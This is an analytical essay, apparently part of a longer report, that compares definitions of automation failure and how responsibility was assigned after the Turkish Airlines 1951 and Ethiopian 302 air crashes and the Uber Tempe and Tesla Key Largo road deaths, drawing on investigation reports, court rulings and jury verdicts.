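Van Paassen and colleagues judge automation failure by the support that operators receive, even when the hardware works "as programmed and wired". The crew had assigned the autothrottle the task of holding 144 knots, and it stopped doing so. On this functional view it failed, regardless of whether the cause was an antenna, a computer or a line in a specification.

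The functional view also places the start of the failure more than a minute after the landing mode engaged. The mode engaged when the aircraft left 2,000 feet, but the crew wanted to slow down, so idle thrust suited them. They lost the autothrottle's support only when the aircraft needed power again. Nothing changed at that moment, which helps to explain why they missed the failure, since they would have had to notice that the levers had not moved.

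In their proposed classification, van Paassen and colleagues count flight 1951 as a systemic failure because the autothrottle reduced power while the autopilot kept the aircraft on its path. Either action alone would have been less dangerous. With the power at idle and no autopilot holding the glide path, the nose could have dropped and the aircraft might have kept its speed, though it would have come down short of the runway. Van Paassen and colleagues describe the automation of older aircraft such as the 737 as "notoriously fragmented" and find a similar interaction in the later 737 MAX crashes.

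The second criterion, whether operators can achieve their goals, depends on "meaningful control", a real possibility of steering the outcome. The crew had clearly lost the automation's support, but whether they had also lost control before the stall warning is debatable. The pilots could have pressed the go-around button, held the thrust levers forward by hand or disconnected the autothrottle. They did not understand how the altimeter was affecting the autothrottle, but their speed was on the display in front of them and the remedy for low speed is the same whatever the cause. However, when the first officer did add power, the autothrottle reduced it again within about a second.

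### A bad design or a bad copy

Philosophers have asked whether software can malfunction at all. A toaster can malfunction because it has a loose wire that others of the same design lack, but copies of a program do not wear out or differ from one another in this way. *On Malfunctioning Software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) distinguishes dysfunction, where an artefact does not or cannot do what it is supposed to do, from misfunction, where it may do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects. The paper concludes that software, considered as a design (a type) rather than as individual copies (tokens), can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

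By this account, the autothrottle on flight 1951 was no worse than any other with the same software, since all of them would have closed the throttles on the same inputs. The logic that helps an aircraft settle onto the runway had a harmful effect when one altimeter gave a false low reading, so the design misfunctioned.

The altimeter is physical equipment, so a single unit can be defective, and the one on this aircraft repeatedly gave wrong heights. But several airlines had the same problem, and the computer passed its tests after the crash. This suggests that the cause was at least partly the design, or the conditions in which the equipment operated.

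Replacing a part can fix a bad copy but is little help if the design is at fault. Turkish Airlines tried replacement for years. Its technicians swapped parts between aircraft, fitted new ones and sealed the antennas against moisture, but the wrong height readings continued. If someone had asked early on whether the problem lay in the copies or in the design, the airlines and Boeing might have spent less effort on antennas and more on the autothrottle's dependence on one of them.

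The line between dysfunction and misfunction is harder to draw. If the autothrottle's job was to follow its mode logic, it misfunctioned, because it did so with a terrible side effect, but if its job was to hold the selected speed, it dysfunctioned, because it did not do so at all for the last half-minute. Floridi and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the level of abstraction, meaning how much detail a description of the artefact includes. This is reasonable as philosophy, but it means two investigators could use the same definitions and still choose different labels.

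### The broad definition

The broad definition depends on what the crew expected. They expected the autothrottle to hold their speed, and when the stall warning came they evidently expected to be able to move the levers by hand. The automation met neither expectation, so by this definition it failed both times. The Dutch Safety Board describes what happened to the crew as an "automation surprise".

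The automation also failed several times before that. A landing gear warning sounded above 8,000 feet, when the plane was not about to land. Guidance bars disappeared from the captain's display, and an amber light warned against arming the speed brakes. Nearly all of these problems came from the same altimeter, so a researcher counting automation failures would need a rule for deciding whether flight 1951 had one failure or half a dozen.

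The crew largely caused one surprise themselves by trying to switch on the second autopilot before selecting the approach mode, which the system does not allow. With working altimeters, the aircraft would have changed from the right autopilot to the left. Because the left one had stored the false height, it would not engage, and for a short time no autopilot was on. The first officer then announced that the second autopilot was engaged, when only one was. Under the broad definition, the automation would have failed here even with nothing wrong on the aircraft, because the crew expected two autopilots and could have had only one. Caldwell's student pilot raises the same difficulty, but these were qualified airline pilots on a passenger flight.

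In the table, the last column gives the point on which people who share a definition could still disagree.

| Definition | Did the autothrottle fail? | What else failed? | What is open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No, unless the altimeter counts as part of it | The left altimeter system | Whether −8 feet was a wrong output |
| Fault, error and failure | Yes, through an inadequate specification | The left altimeter system, earlier in the chain | Who decides that a specification is adequate |
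| Functional | Yes, once the aircraft needed power | The autothrottle and autopilot in combination | Whether the crew still had meaningful control |
| Design and copies | Its design misfunctioned | The altimeter, as a copy and perhaps as a design | What the autothrottle's job was |
| Broad | Yes | Every other system that surprised the crew | What the crew expected |

### Two standards for road vehicles

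A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish equipment that breaks from equipment that works but is not good enough. The car industry has a separate safety standard for each. ISO 26262, from 2011, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit in a brake controller or a bug in its software. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when an intact camera misses a pedestrian in low sun or a specification leaves out a situation that occurs on real roads. The standard calls these shortcomings functional insufficiencies, and it also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

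Neither standard applies to aircraft, but they can still be used to classify what failed on flight 1951. The autothrottle's reliance on a single height reading would be an insufficient specification under ISO 21448. The altimeter is harder to classify because nobody established why it read −8 feet. A corroded connector would be a malfunction under ISO 26262. If snow or ice made a working altimeter pick up its own signal, that would be an insufficiency under ISO 21448. Thales suspected a combination of ice or snow and corrosion, which would fall under both standards.

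The advantage of this arrangement over a single definition of failure is that a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility for a hazard by showing that nothing malfunctioned, since the other standard then applies. ISO 26262 also requires engineers to plan for faulty sensors, so a designer could not treat a bad altimeter as someone else's responsibility. But classifying a case requires knowing its mechanism, which a long investigation of flight 1951 did not find, and people coding accidents from short reports would often know less.

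### What the displays showed the crew

Mumaw regards much of this sorting as a distraction and wants human factors specialists to concentrate on displays. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a crew should be able to learn from the interface: the automation's state, its current targets, its limits in reaching them, whether it is nearing an operational boundary, whether its data are valid, whether the situation is operationally reasonable, and how to intervene.

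The displays on flight 1951 performed poorly on most items in this list. The word RETARD showed the autothrottle's state, but studies have found that pilots often do not look at these mode labels, and the same word can appear during an ordinary descent with the throttles closed. The selected speed remained on the display although the autothrottle was no longer maintaining it. No flag marked the left altimeter's data as invalid, and no alert warned the crew that landing thrust was inappropriate so far above the ground. The procedure for recovering from an approaching stall did not include disconnecting the autothrottle first.

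The crew needed the same information under all five definitions, so this analysis does not depend on whether the autothrottle failed. It also leads directly to possible improvements. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning, since flashing colours had not been enough.

Skraaning and Jamieson reply that focusing only on interfaces limits the profession unnecessarily. They also call the approach reactive, because it corrects displays after accidents have exposed their flaws. They would first identify the recurring mechanisms that make automation go wrong, then decide how to prevent them or reduce their effects, through displays or other means. Calling the approach reactive is a little unfair, since they also learn about mechanisms from past accidents and drew on Mumaw's cases when they revised their taxonomy.

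Their main point is stronger. A display can warn that two altimeters disagree only if someone has foreseen the possibility and written software to compare them. In 2004, Boeing also relied on the interface. It knew that the autothrottle could close the throttles too early and counted on the cockpit warnings to prompt the pilots to intervene. Experimenters can test whether a busy crew would notice those warnings, but only if they know about this kind of failure and can reproduce it in a simulator.

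## Ethiopian Airlines flight 302: investigators who disagreed on the cause

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 bound for Nairobi, crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. As at Schiphol ten years earlier, a sensor on the left side of the aircraft gave a false reading and an automatic system acted on it. Investigators from Ethiopia, the United States and France worked from the same flight recorders and agreed that the automation helped cause the crash, but they gave three different accounts of why it happened.

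### How MCAS worked

The automatic system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computers. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. When a sensor indicated a very large angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so a pilot had to pull harder on the control column to stall the aircraft. MCAS operated only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted.

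Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) led the inquiry. According to EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. An uninterrupted activation on flight 302 lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser about 2.5 of the 17 degrees available. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still reported a large angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again from the stabiliser's current position. To end the cycle, the crew had to disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches, after which they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

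The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. The alert meant to warn pilots when the two readings differed worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Ethiopian Airlines had not chosen.

### What pilots had been told

Pilots had not heard of MCAS when it contributed to the crash of another 737 MAX, Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018. Boeing had left MCAS out of its manuals and the computer course for pilots moving to the MAX. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued an emergency directive the next day.

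SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reproduces the main text of the bulletin. Boeing warned that false angle-of-attack data could make the trim system push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but it might restart five seconds later and would keep recurring until they used the cutout switches. Boeing referred them to an existing checklist for a "runaway" stabiliser, meaning one that moves without a crew command.

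The EAIB criticises this guidance in passages reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The sensor can fail at any time, while MCAS activates only when the autopilot is off. Boeing wrote that the sensor problem itself occurs "during manual flight only", so a pilot could have concluded that engaging the autopilot would solve the whole problem. The FAA directive also did not mention that MCAS needs the flaps to be up, so crews did not know that leaving the flaps out would keep it from activating.

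### The flight

The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude displays became unreliable. He engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected after 32 seconds. By then he had called for the flaps to come up, and when they finished retracting, MCAS activated.

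The first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where one unit is one degree and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain trimmed back for about two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. A second activation took the stabiliser to 0.4. The captain then held the switch for nine seconds, which brought the stabiliser back to 2.3. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and a third MCAS command had no effect.

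This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser far from where it needed to be. For the next two and a half minutes the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its speed limit of 340 knots. The first officer tried the manual wheel and reported it was not working. The crew then most probably turned the cutout switches back on. They trimmed twice briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated a fourth time. The aircraft was diving at 500 knots when the recording ended.

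### Three official accounts

Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Other participating countries comment on the draft report, and the lead investigators must incorporate the substance of those comments or, on request, append them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent its last comments in March 2022, but the EAIB's final report that December linked to an older version. In a press release, NTSB (2022) announced the "unusual step" of publishing the comments itself. The French investigators, the BEA, had the same complaint and published their comments with *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

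The three bodies had different connections to the case. The EAIB is part of Ethiopia's transport ministry, and the airline and the national aviation authority were its technical advisers. The NTSB represented the country that designed and built the aircraft, and its advisers included the company that made the sensor. The BEA took part because Ethiopia asked it to read the damaged recorders. These connections are a reason to check who supplied each piece of evidence, but they do not show that any finding is wrong.

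| Question | EAIB (Ethiopia) | NTSB (United States) | BEA (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why was the sensor reading false? | An electrical fault, probably dating from production | A foreign object, most likely a bird, broke the vane | The same as the NTSB |
| Was MCAS a cause? | Yes, the only probable cause, set off by the false reading | Yes, along with the crew's use of trim and thrust | Yes, along with the crew's actions and poor coordination |
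| Could the crew have recovered? | No, the forces were beyond them | Yes, by following the existing procedures | No direct verdict, but too little trim and too much thrust made the forces unmanageable |
| Had the airline prepared its crews? | Boeing's information and training were inadequate | No, although Boeing had supplied the information | The airline could not tell whether pilots had understood the information |

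### What broke the sensor

The angle-of-attack sensor has a small vane that turns with the airflow and a heater that keeps ice off it. The EAIB attributes the false reading to this heater losing power because of a defect in the aircraft's wiring or in the sensor. Its evidence is mostly earlier faults on the aircraft. From eighteen days after delivery, pilots reported erratic altitude and vertical speed readings and said the aircraft rolled while on autopilot. Three days before the crash, the auxiliary power unit, a backup source of electricity, shut itself down. The captain's power socket had also stopped working. The EAIB points out that a bird strike cannot explain any of these faults.

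The aircraft's electrical faults do not rule out a bird strike. The EAIB's own review of the maintenance records found no report that the problems came back after repair, although the EAIB cautions that intermittent faults are hard to fix permanently.

The NTSB and the BEA rely on the sensor's recorded data, which show the reading jumping to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second. A loss of heating would not obviously cause such a jump. Collins Aerospace, the sensor's manufacturer, examined the possible internal failures and found that none fitted the data, but earlier cases in which a bird had partly broken off a vane did. The BEA adds that the impact would also have broken the heater's wires. It therefore accepts that the heater lost power but treats this as a result of the damage, whereas the EAIB treats it as the origin of the failure.

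The EAIB also found no bird remains or pieces of the vane near the runway. According to the American comments on AeroInside, the search took place eight days after the crash and left out the area around taxiway D, which the aircraft was flying over when the reading went wrong. The EAIB had identified a bird hazard at this airport after an eagle disabled a Boeing 767 engine in November 2018.

A bird strike is the better-supported explanation. The main reservation is that the sensor's manufacturer did the analysis and the BEA relies on the same work, so the two agencies' agreement is less independent than it looks. That is a good reason to repeat the tests rather than reject them. The disagreement is about a physical event, so more evidence could settle it. Another laboratory could cut the heater power on one identical sensor, break the vane off a second, and compare both outputs with the recording.

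### Whether the crew could have recovered

The EAIB says that MCAS made the aircraft unrecoverable, while the NTSB says that proper use of the existing procedures would have saved it. These findings are largely compatible if they refer to recoveries begun at different points in the flight.

The EAIB's best evidence concerns the period after the crew had used the cutout switches. The stabiliser was 2.7 units out of position, and each unit takes 15 turns of the manual wheel, so the first officer needed about 40 turns. Boeing's test rig could reproduce an error of only 1.5 units at that speed, and even then the wheel was extremely difficult to turn. Boeing's training manual suggested relieving the load on the stabiliser first, which meant easing off the control column. But the nose dropped whenever only one pilot pulled, and at times the aircraft was descending at 2,500 feet a minute. The EAIB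 concludes that no one could reasonably expect the crew to apply the necessary force.

The NTSB focuses mainly on what the crew could have done earlier. It argues that the aircraft would have remained controllable if they had reduced thrust manually and used the electric trim properly. The captain's nine-second input provides some support for this, because it completely reversed the second activation. The BEA points out that he had not reversed the first one.

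The recorded stabiliser positions allow a rough estimate of how long the captain would have had to trim to undo the first MCAS activation. He moved the stabiliser 1.9 units in nine seconds, or about 0.2 units a second, which is slower than MCAS moved it. At that rate he would have needed about twelve seconds, but he trimmed for only two in response. The EAIB notes that pilots usually trim for two or three seconds at a time. Recovery at this stage was therefore physically possible, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a description of MCAS. However, it required an input several times longer than the captain was used to making.

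In simulator sessions after the crash, pilots said it felt instinctive to keep trimming until the force on the column eased, but they were re-enacting the flight and knew what would happen.

The excessive speed raises a similar problem. The false reading had also stopped the autothrottle from reducing thrust after take-off, without any warning, and the EAIB found no flight crew manual that mentioned this possibility. The NTSB replies that pilots do not need to understand such a fault, because the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed both require them to disconnect the autothrottle. The NTSB and the BEA also say that messages on both pilots' displays warned that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The recorder did not store these messages and neither pilot mentioned them, but calculations and simulator tests indicate that they appeared. The EAIB suggests that the pilots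 may have been looking elsewhere.

More tests could settle part of this dispute. Engineers could build a rig that reproduces the full 2.7-unit error, and researchers could expose crews to the same alarms without warning and count how many recover. But if three crews in ten recovered, the NTSB could correctly say that recovery was possible, and the EAIB could correctly say that nobody should have counted on it. The two agencies would still have to agree on which moment in the flight they meant, and on whether "could have recovered" refers to a crew that follows every procedure or to an ordinary crew under those conditions.

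### Which true causes to name

The EAIB's ten contributing factors, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, cover the reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's safety analysis, the missing alert, the training and the manuals. None of them mentions the crew or the airline. Yet in its analysis the EAIB accepts that trying to engage the autopilot during a stall warning and turning the cutout switches back on were both inconsistent with the procedure. It agrees with the other two agencies about much of what the pilots did but does not count those actions among the causes.

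The same event can appear under different headings, as with the seven explanations that Leveson lists for the Cali crash. The captain trimmed for two seconds after the first activation. The NTSB lists this as inadequate use of the trim, while the EAIB lists Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation with normal use of the controls. Both statements are true, but the NTSB's suggests better training and the EAIB's a different design.

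The investigators also disagree about the airline's part. The BEA criticises Ethiopian Airlines for distributing the information about MCAS only through Logipad, an electronic system that could not confirm whether pilots had read and understood it. The EAIB instead criticises Boeing for failing to answer the airline's questions after the Lion Air crash. The NTSB objects that Boeing replied on 3 December 2018 and told the airline to use the cutout switches if the stabiliser moved by itself while the crew saw the effects of a false reading. The correspondence cannot show whether that reply was good enough. In January 2023, the NTSB added that the EAIB's finding about missing documentation was misleading, since every MAX operator had received the information four months before the crash (NTSB, 2023).

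Which causes to list depends on what the list is for. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. The longer lists are better for this, because the EAIB's list gives no reason to improve bird control at Addis Ababa or to check whether pilots have understood a bulletin. But a longer list should not make all its causes look equally important. Boeing and the FAA had already tried warning pilots and relying on them to intervene, and a second aircraft crashed four months later. That is strong evidence that the design needed to change, even if a better-prepared crew might have survived.

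Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, fully accepts Boeing's responsibility, but in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, he accuses the EAIB of trying to "sweep under the carpet" the failings of the crew and the airline. He may be right about the motive, but the omissions would matter just as much if they were unintentional. More evidence about the flight would not resolve this part of the dispute, because the agencies could agree on every event and still disagree about which ones were causes. They would need a shared rule, such as listing every condition that someone could realistically have changed to make the crash less likely.

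### Whether the sensor was part of the automation

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, call the problem behind both MAX crashes "wrong, strong and silent" automation. MCAS was wrong because it acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall when it was not. It was strong because it could move the stabiliser repeatedly. It was silent because it gave pilots little sign of what it was doing or would do next.

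The last description needs some qualification, because two trim wheels in the cockpit turn audibly whenever the stabiliser's motor runs. They also turn during ordinary trimming, so their movement does not identify MCAS. The flight recorder had no separate signal for MCAS either, so investigators had to infer each activation from the flap position, the autopilot state, and the stabiliser's commands and speed.

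Dekker and Woods argue that Boeing's engineers treated only the control software as "the MCAS system" and left out the sensors, the alerts and the means for pilots to intervene. Many people could then claim that the automation had not failed, since the software did what its designers intended with the data it received. In their view, defining the system this narrowly makes automation look more reliable than it is, because it excludes the parts most likely to cause trouble. "Performed as designed" may be literally true of the software, but most listeners also take it to mean that nothing was wrong with the automation.

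The NTSB did not use the narrow boundary to clear MCAS, so this criticism does not apply to it, though it is fair to anyone who did. The NTSB agreed that the nose-down commands belonged in the probable cause and wanted to add the crew's actions. It did not have to decide whether the software had failed, because a system can contribute to an accident while meeting its specification, as the autothrottle did at Schiphol.

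The EAIB put the most weight on MCAS, but it also treated the sensor as separate from MCAS. It wrote in its analysis that defective sensors triggered both accidents and that MCAS would otherwise have remained a hidden threat. The NTSB also treated the sensor as separate, yet it disagreed with the EAIB about the crew. So where investigators draw the boundary of MCAS does not predict whom they will hold responsible.

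Another of Dekker and Woods's arguments applies more directly to the NTSB. They object that analysts who find an escape route in hindsight have time and knowledge that the pilots lacked, and that some of them conclude that the system needs no changes. The NTSB did not conclude this, and had already made seven safety recommendations to the FAA in 2019 in response to the two crashes. But its claim about recovery does depend on hindsight. The NTSB knew that the stall warning was false and which of the many alerts mattered, while the captain had to work this out in the first two minutes of the flight, with little attention to spare from holding up the nose.

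## Two road deaths: how courts and the public divide blame between driver and machine

Accident investigators can list as many causes as the evidence supports, but courts also have to decide whether to punish someone and who should pay. They faced these questions after road deaths in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. In both cases the car's sensors detected the obstacle, the car did not brake for it, and the person at the wheel was looking down. Uber faced no criminal charge over the Tempe death, while a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over the one in Key Largo.

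### Tempe: an expected failure

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the backup driver, whose job was to take over if the system made a mistake.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not correctly predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that braking within its limits could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency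 if braking would only make the crash less severe, so it relied on Vasquez to respond. She had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

This is a clearer automation failure than either air accident, even under the narrow definition, because the system's prediction was wrong. The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It reasoned that a system still in development will sometimes fail, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. Vasquez was one safeguard. Uber had removed others by switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking and by cutting the crew from two people to one. It also rarely used the cameras in its cars to check on drivers.

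The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and lack of protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, noted that Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. On the fatal trip, she spent 34% of the time looking at her phone. He thought Uber's managers had become complacent too, since they dropped the second crew member when testing seemed to be going well.

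The probable cause is about the driver, but the NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle agencies and Uber. None simply tells drivers to pay more attention. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that Vasquez's distraction was a typical effect of complacency, since another driver in the same job could easily have become distracted too.

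### The prosecution of the backup driver

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when".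 Both statements can be true, because a person can fail at a job that her employer designed in a way that made failure predictable.

The two sides also disagreed about a fact that affects Uber's share of the blame. The NTSB found that Vasquez was streaming a television show on her personal phone and looking down at it. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, the distraction came partly from her job. Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury had to choose between these accounts. No civil jury decided Uber's share of the fault either, because the company settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

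### Key Largo: a driver who overrode the speed limit

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Autopilot restricted the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

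The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of them and did not apply its emergency brakes. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had shown McGee a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it.

McGee testified that he knew it was his job to react to stop signs, but that he thought the car would stop for a parked car when Autopilot was on. The automation therefore failed under the broad definition. It is unclear whether it failed under the narrow definition, because the two sides disagreed about whether automatic braking was still active after he pressed the accelerator.

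### What the victims' side had to prove

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla on four grounds. According to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the court dismissed the claims of defective manufacture (that a particular car departs from its intended design) and negligent misrepresentation before trial. Defective design and failure to warn went to the jury, which therefore did not have to decide whether McGee's car was built as designed. Product liability law thus separates a defect in one copy from a defect in the design, much as Floridi and colleagues do for software.

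*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. This resembles the broad definition of automation failure, but uses an ordinary consumer's expectations instead of the actual operator's. A misunderstanding like that of Caldwell's student pilot therefore doesn't make a machine defective if only one person has it, though it might if most users shared it.

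The risk-utility test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. This is close to asking whether the specification was adequate. Florida law limits hindsight by requiring the jury to judge a product by the state of the art at the time of manufacture.

The victims' side named three features that the car should have had:

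- a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

McGee's record supported the second. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He had also received one earlier on the day of the crash. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on.

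In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in 2019 had all three features and that tests of the most advanced cars showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. It argued that McGee was the sole cause because he had overridden the safety features. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nonexistent hazards, and that nobody needs a warning about running a stop sign while looking for a phone.

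These are good arguments against requiring the extra braking, but they are less convincing about unsuitable roads. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it let drivers use the function elsewhere. The car could evidently detect which kind of road it was on, because it applied the 45 mph restriction only on other roads.

It is harder to show that a block would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that without Autopilot, McGee could still have accelerated and might have been just as distracted. They argued that Autopilot had made him complacent and confused about what the car could do.

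### Dividing the damages

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's side. Tesla's share was $42.57 million and McGee's was $86.43 million. McGee settled separately with the victims, as reported in Outlook Business' *Tesla Asks Judge to Overturn $243m Autopilot Verdict*.

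The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its own conduct and so are not divided by percentage of fault. Tesla therefore owed about 74% of the $329 million total, although the jury assigned it 33% of the responsibility. For punitive damages, the jury instructions defined gross negligence as conduct reckless enough to amount to conscious disregard of other people's safety, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

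Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and the parties disagree about which compensatory figure to use. The trial court used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. Tesla and its supporters use a reduced figure of $42.57 million, which gives a cap of $127.71 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that under the trial court's method, a company 1% responsible for $1 million of harm could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. One could reply that a small share of fault does not prove the conduct was only slightly wrong. But the Florida Supreme Court used the reduced figure in a 2023 tobacco case, which supports Tesla's position.

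The table shows what Tesla would owe if the appeal court accepted various arguments, before interest and costs.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Punitive damages are three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
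| No punitive damages, and the harm is valued at $69m | $22.77m | $0 | $22.77m |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The effect of a fault percentage also depends on who is suing. Marquette Law School notes that in most states a driver who sued Tesla and received this split would collect nothing. If McGee had suffered $1 million of injuries himself, the same conduct by Tesla would entitle him to $330,000 in a state that simply divides damages by fault, but to nothing in a state that bars claimants who are mostly to blame.

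In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

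Tesla's best argument against the punitive damages may be *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeal court rejected such damages over another Autopilot crash. The court reasoned that the technology was state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misusing it. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions, but they need not do so when the facts differ.

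### What the percentages measure

The figures 67% and 33% express how far each party fell short of what it owed to other people. They cannot measure how much of the crash each party caused. McGee could have avoided the crash by watching the road, and if the jury was right about the design, a better one would have prevented it too. In that case, removing either failure would have removed all of the harm rather than a third or two-thirds of it.

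Another jury might have heard the same evidence and split the blame 80% and 20%, and, as with accident causes, nobody could check which split was right. Nor can one verdict show how often juries would agree. The jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash had cleared Tesla entirely, but the driver in that case had been drinking and was himself a plaintiff, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The facts were too different for the two results to show that juries are inconsistent.

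### Why the official answers can differ

The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in civil suits for damages. The NTSB can therefore list a driver, a company and a state agency together without deciding how much each should pay.

A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a defined offence, which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. It does not divide a fixed amount of guilt among defendants, so the decision not to charge Uber had no bearing on how guilty Vasquez was, and neither would a conviction of the company.

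In a civil case, the injured side usually has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, though Florida requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages. The jury divides fault into percentages that must add up to 100, so a larger share for the driver means a smaller one for the company.

It is therefore consistent to say that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to Herzberg's death and that the company committed no crime, though either finding could still be wrong. Because Polk gave no reasons, it is impossible to tell whether she accepted criticisms like those the NTSB later made but thought they fell short of a crime, or whether she saw the facts differently.

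### Experiments on blame

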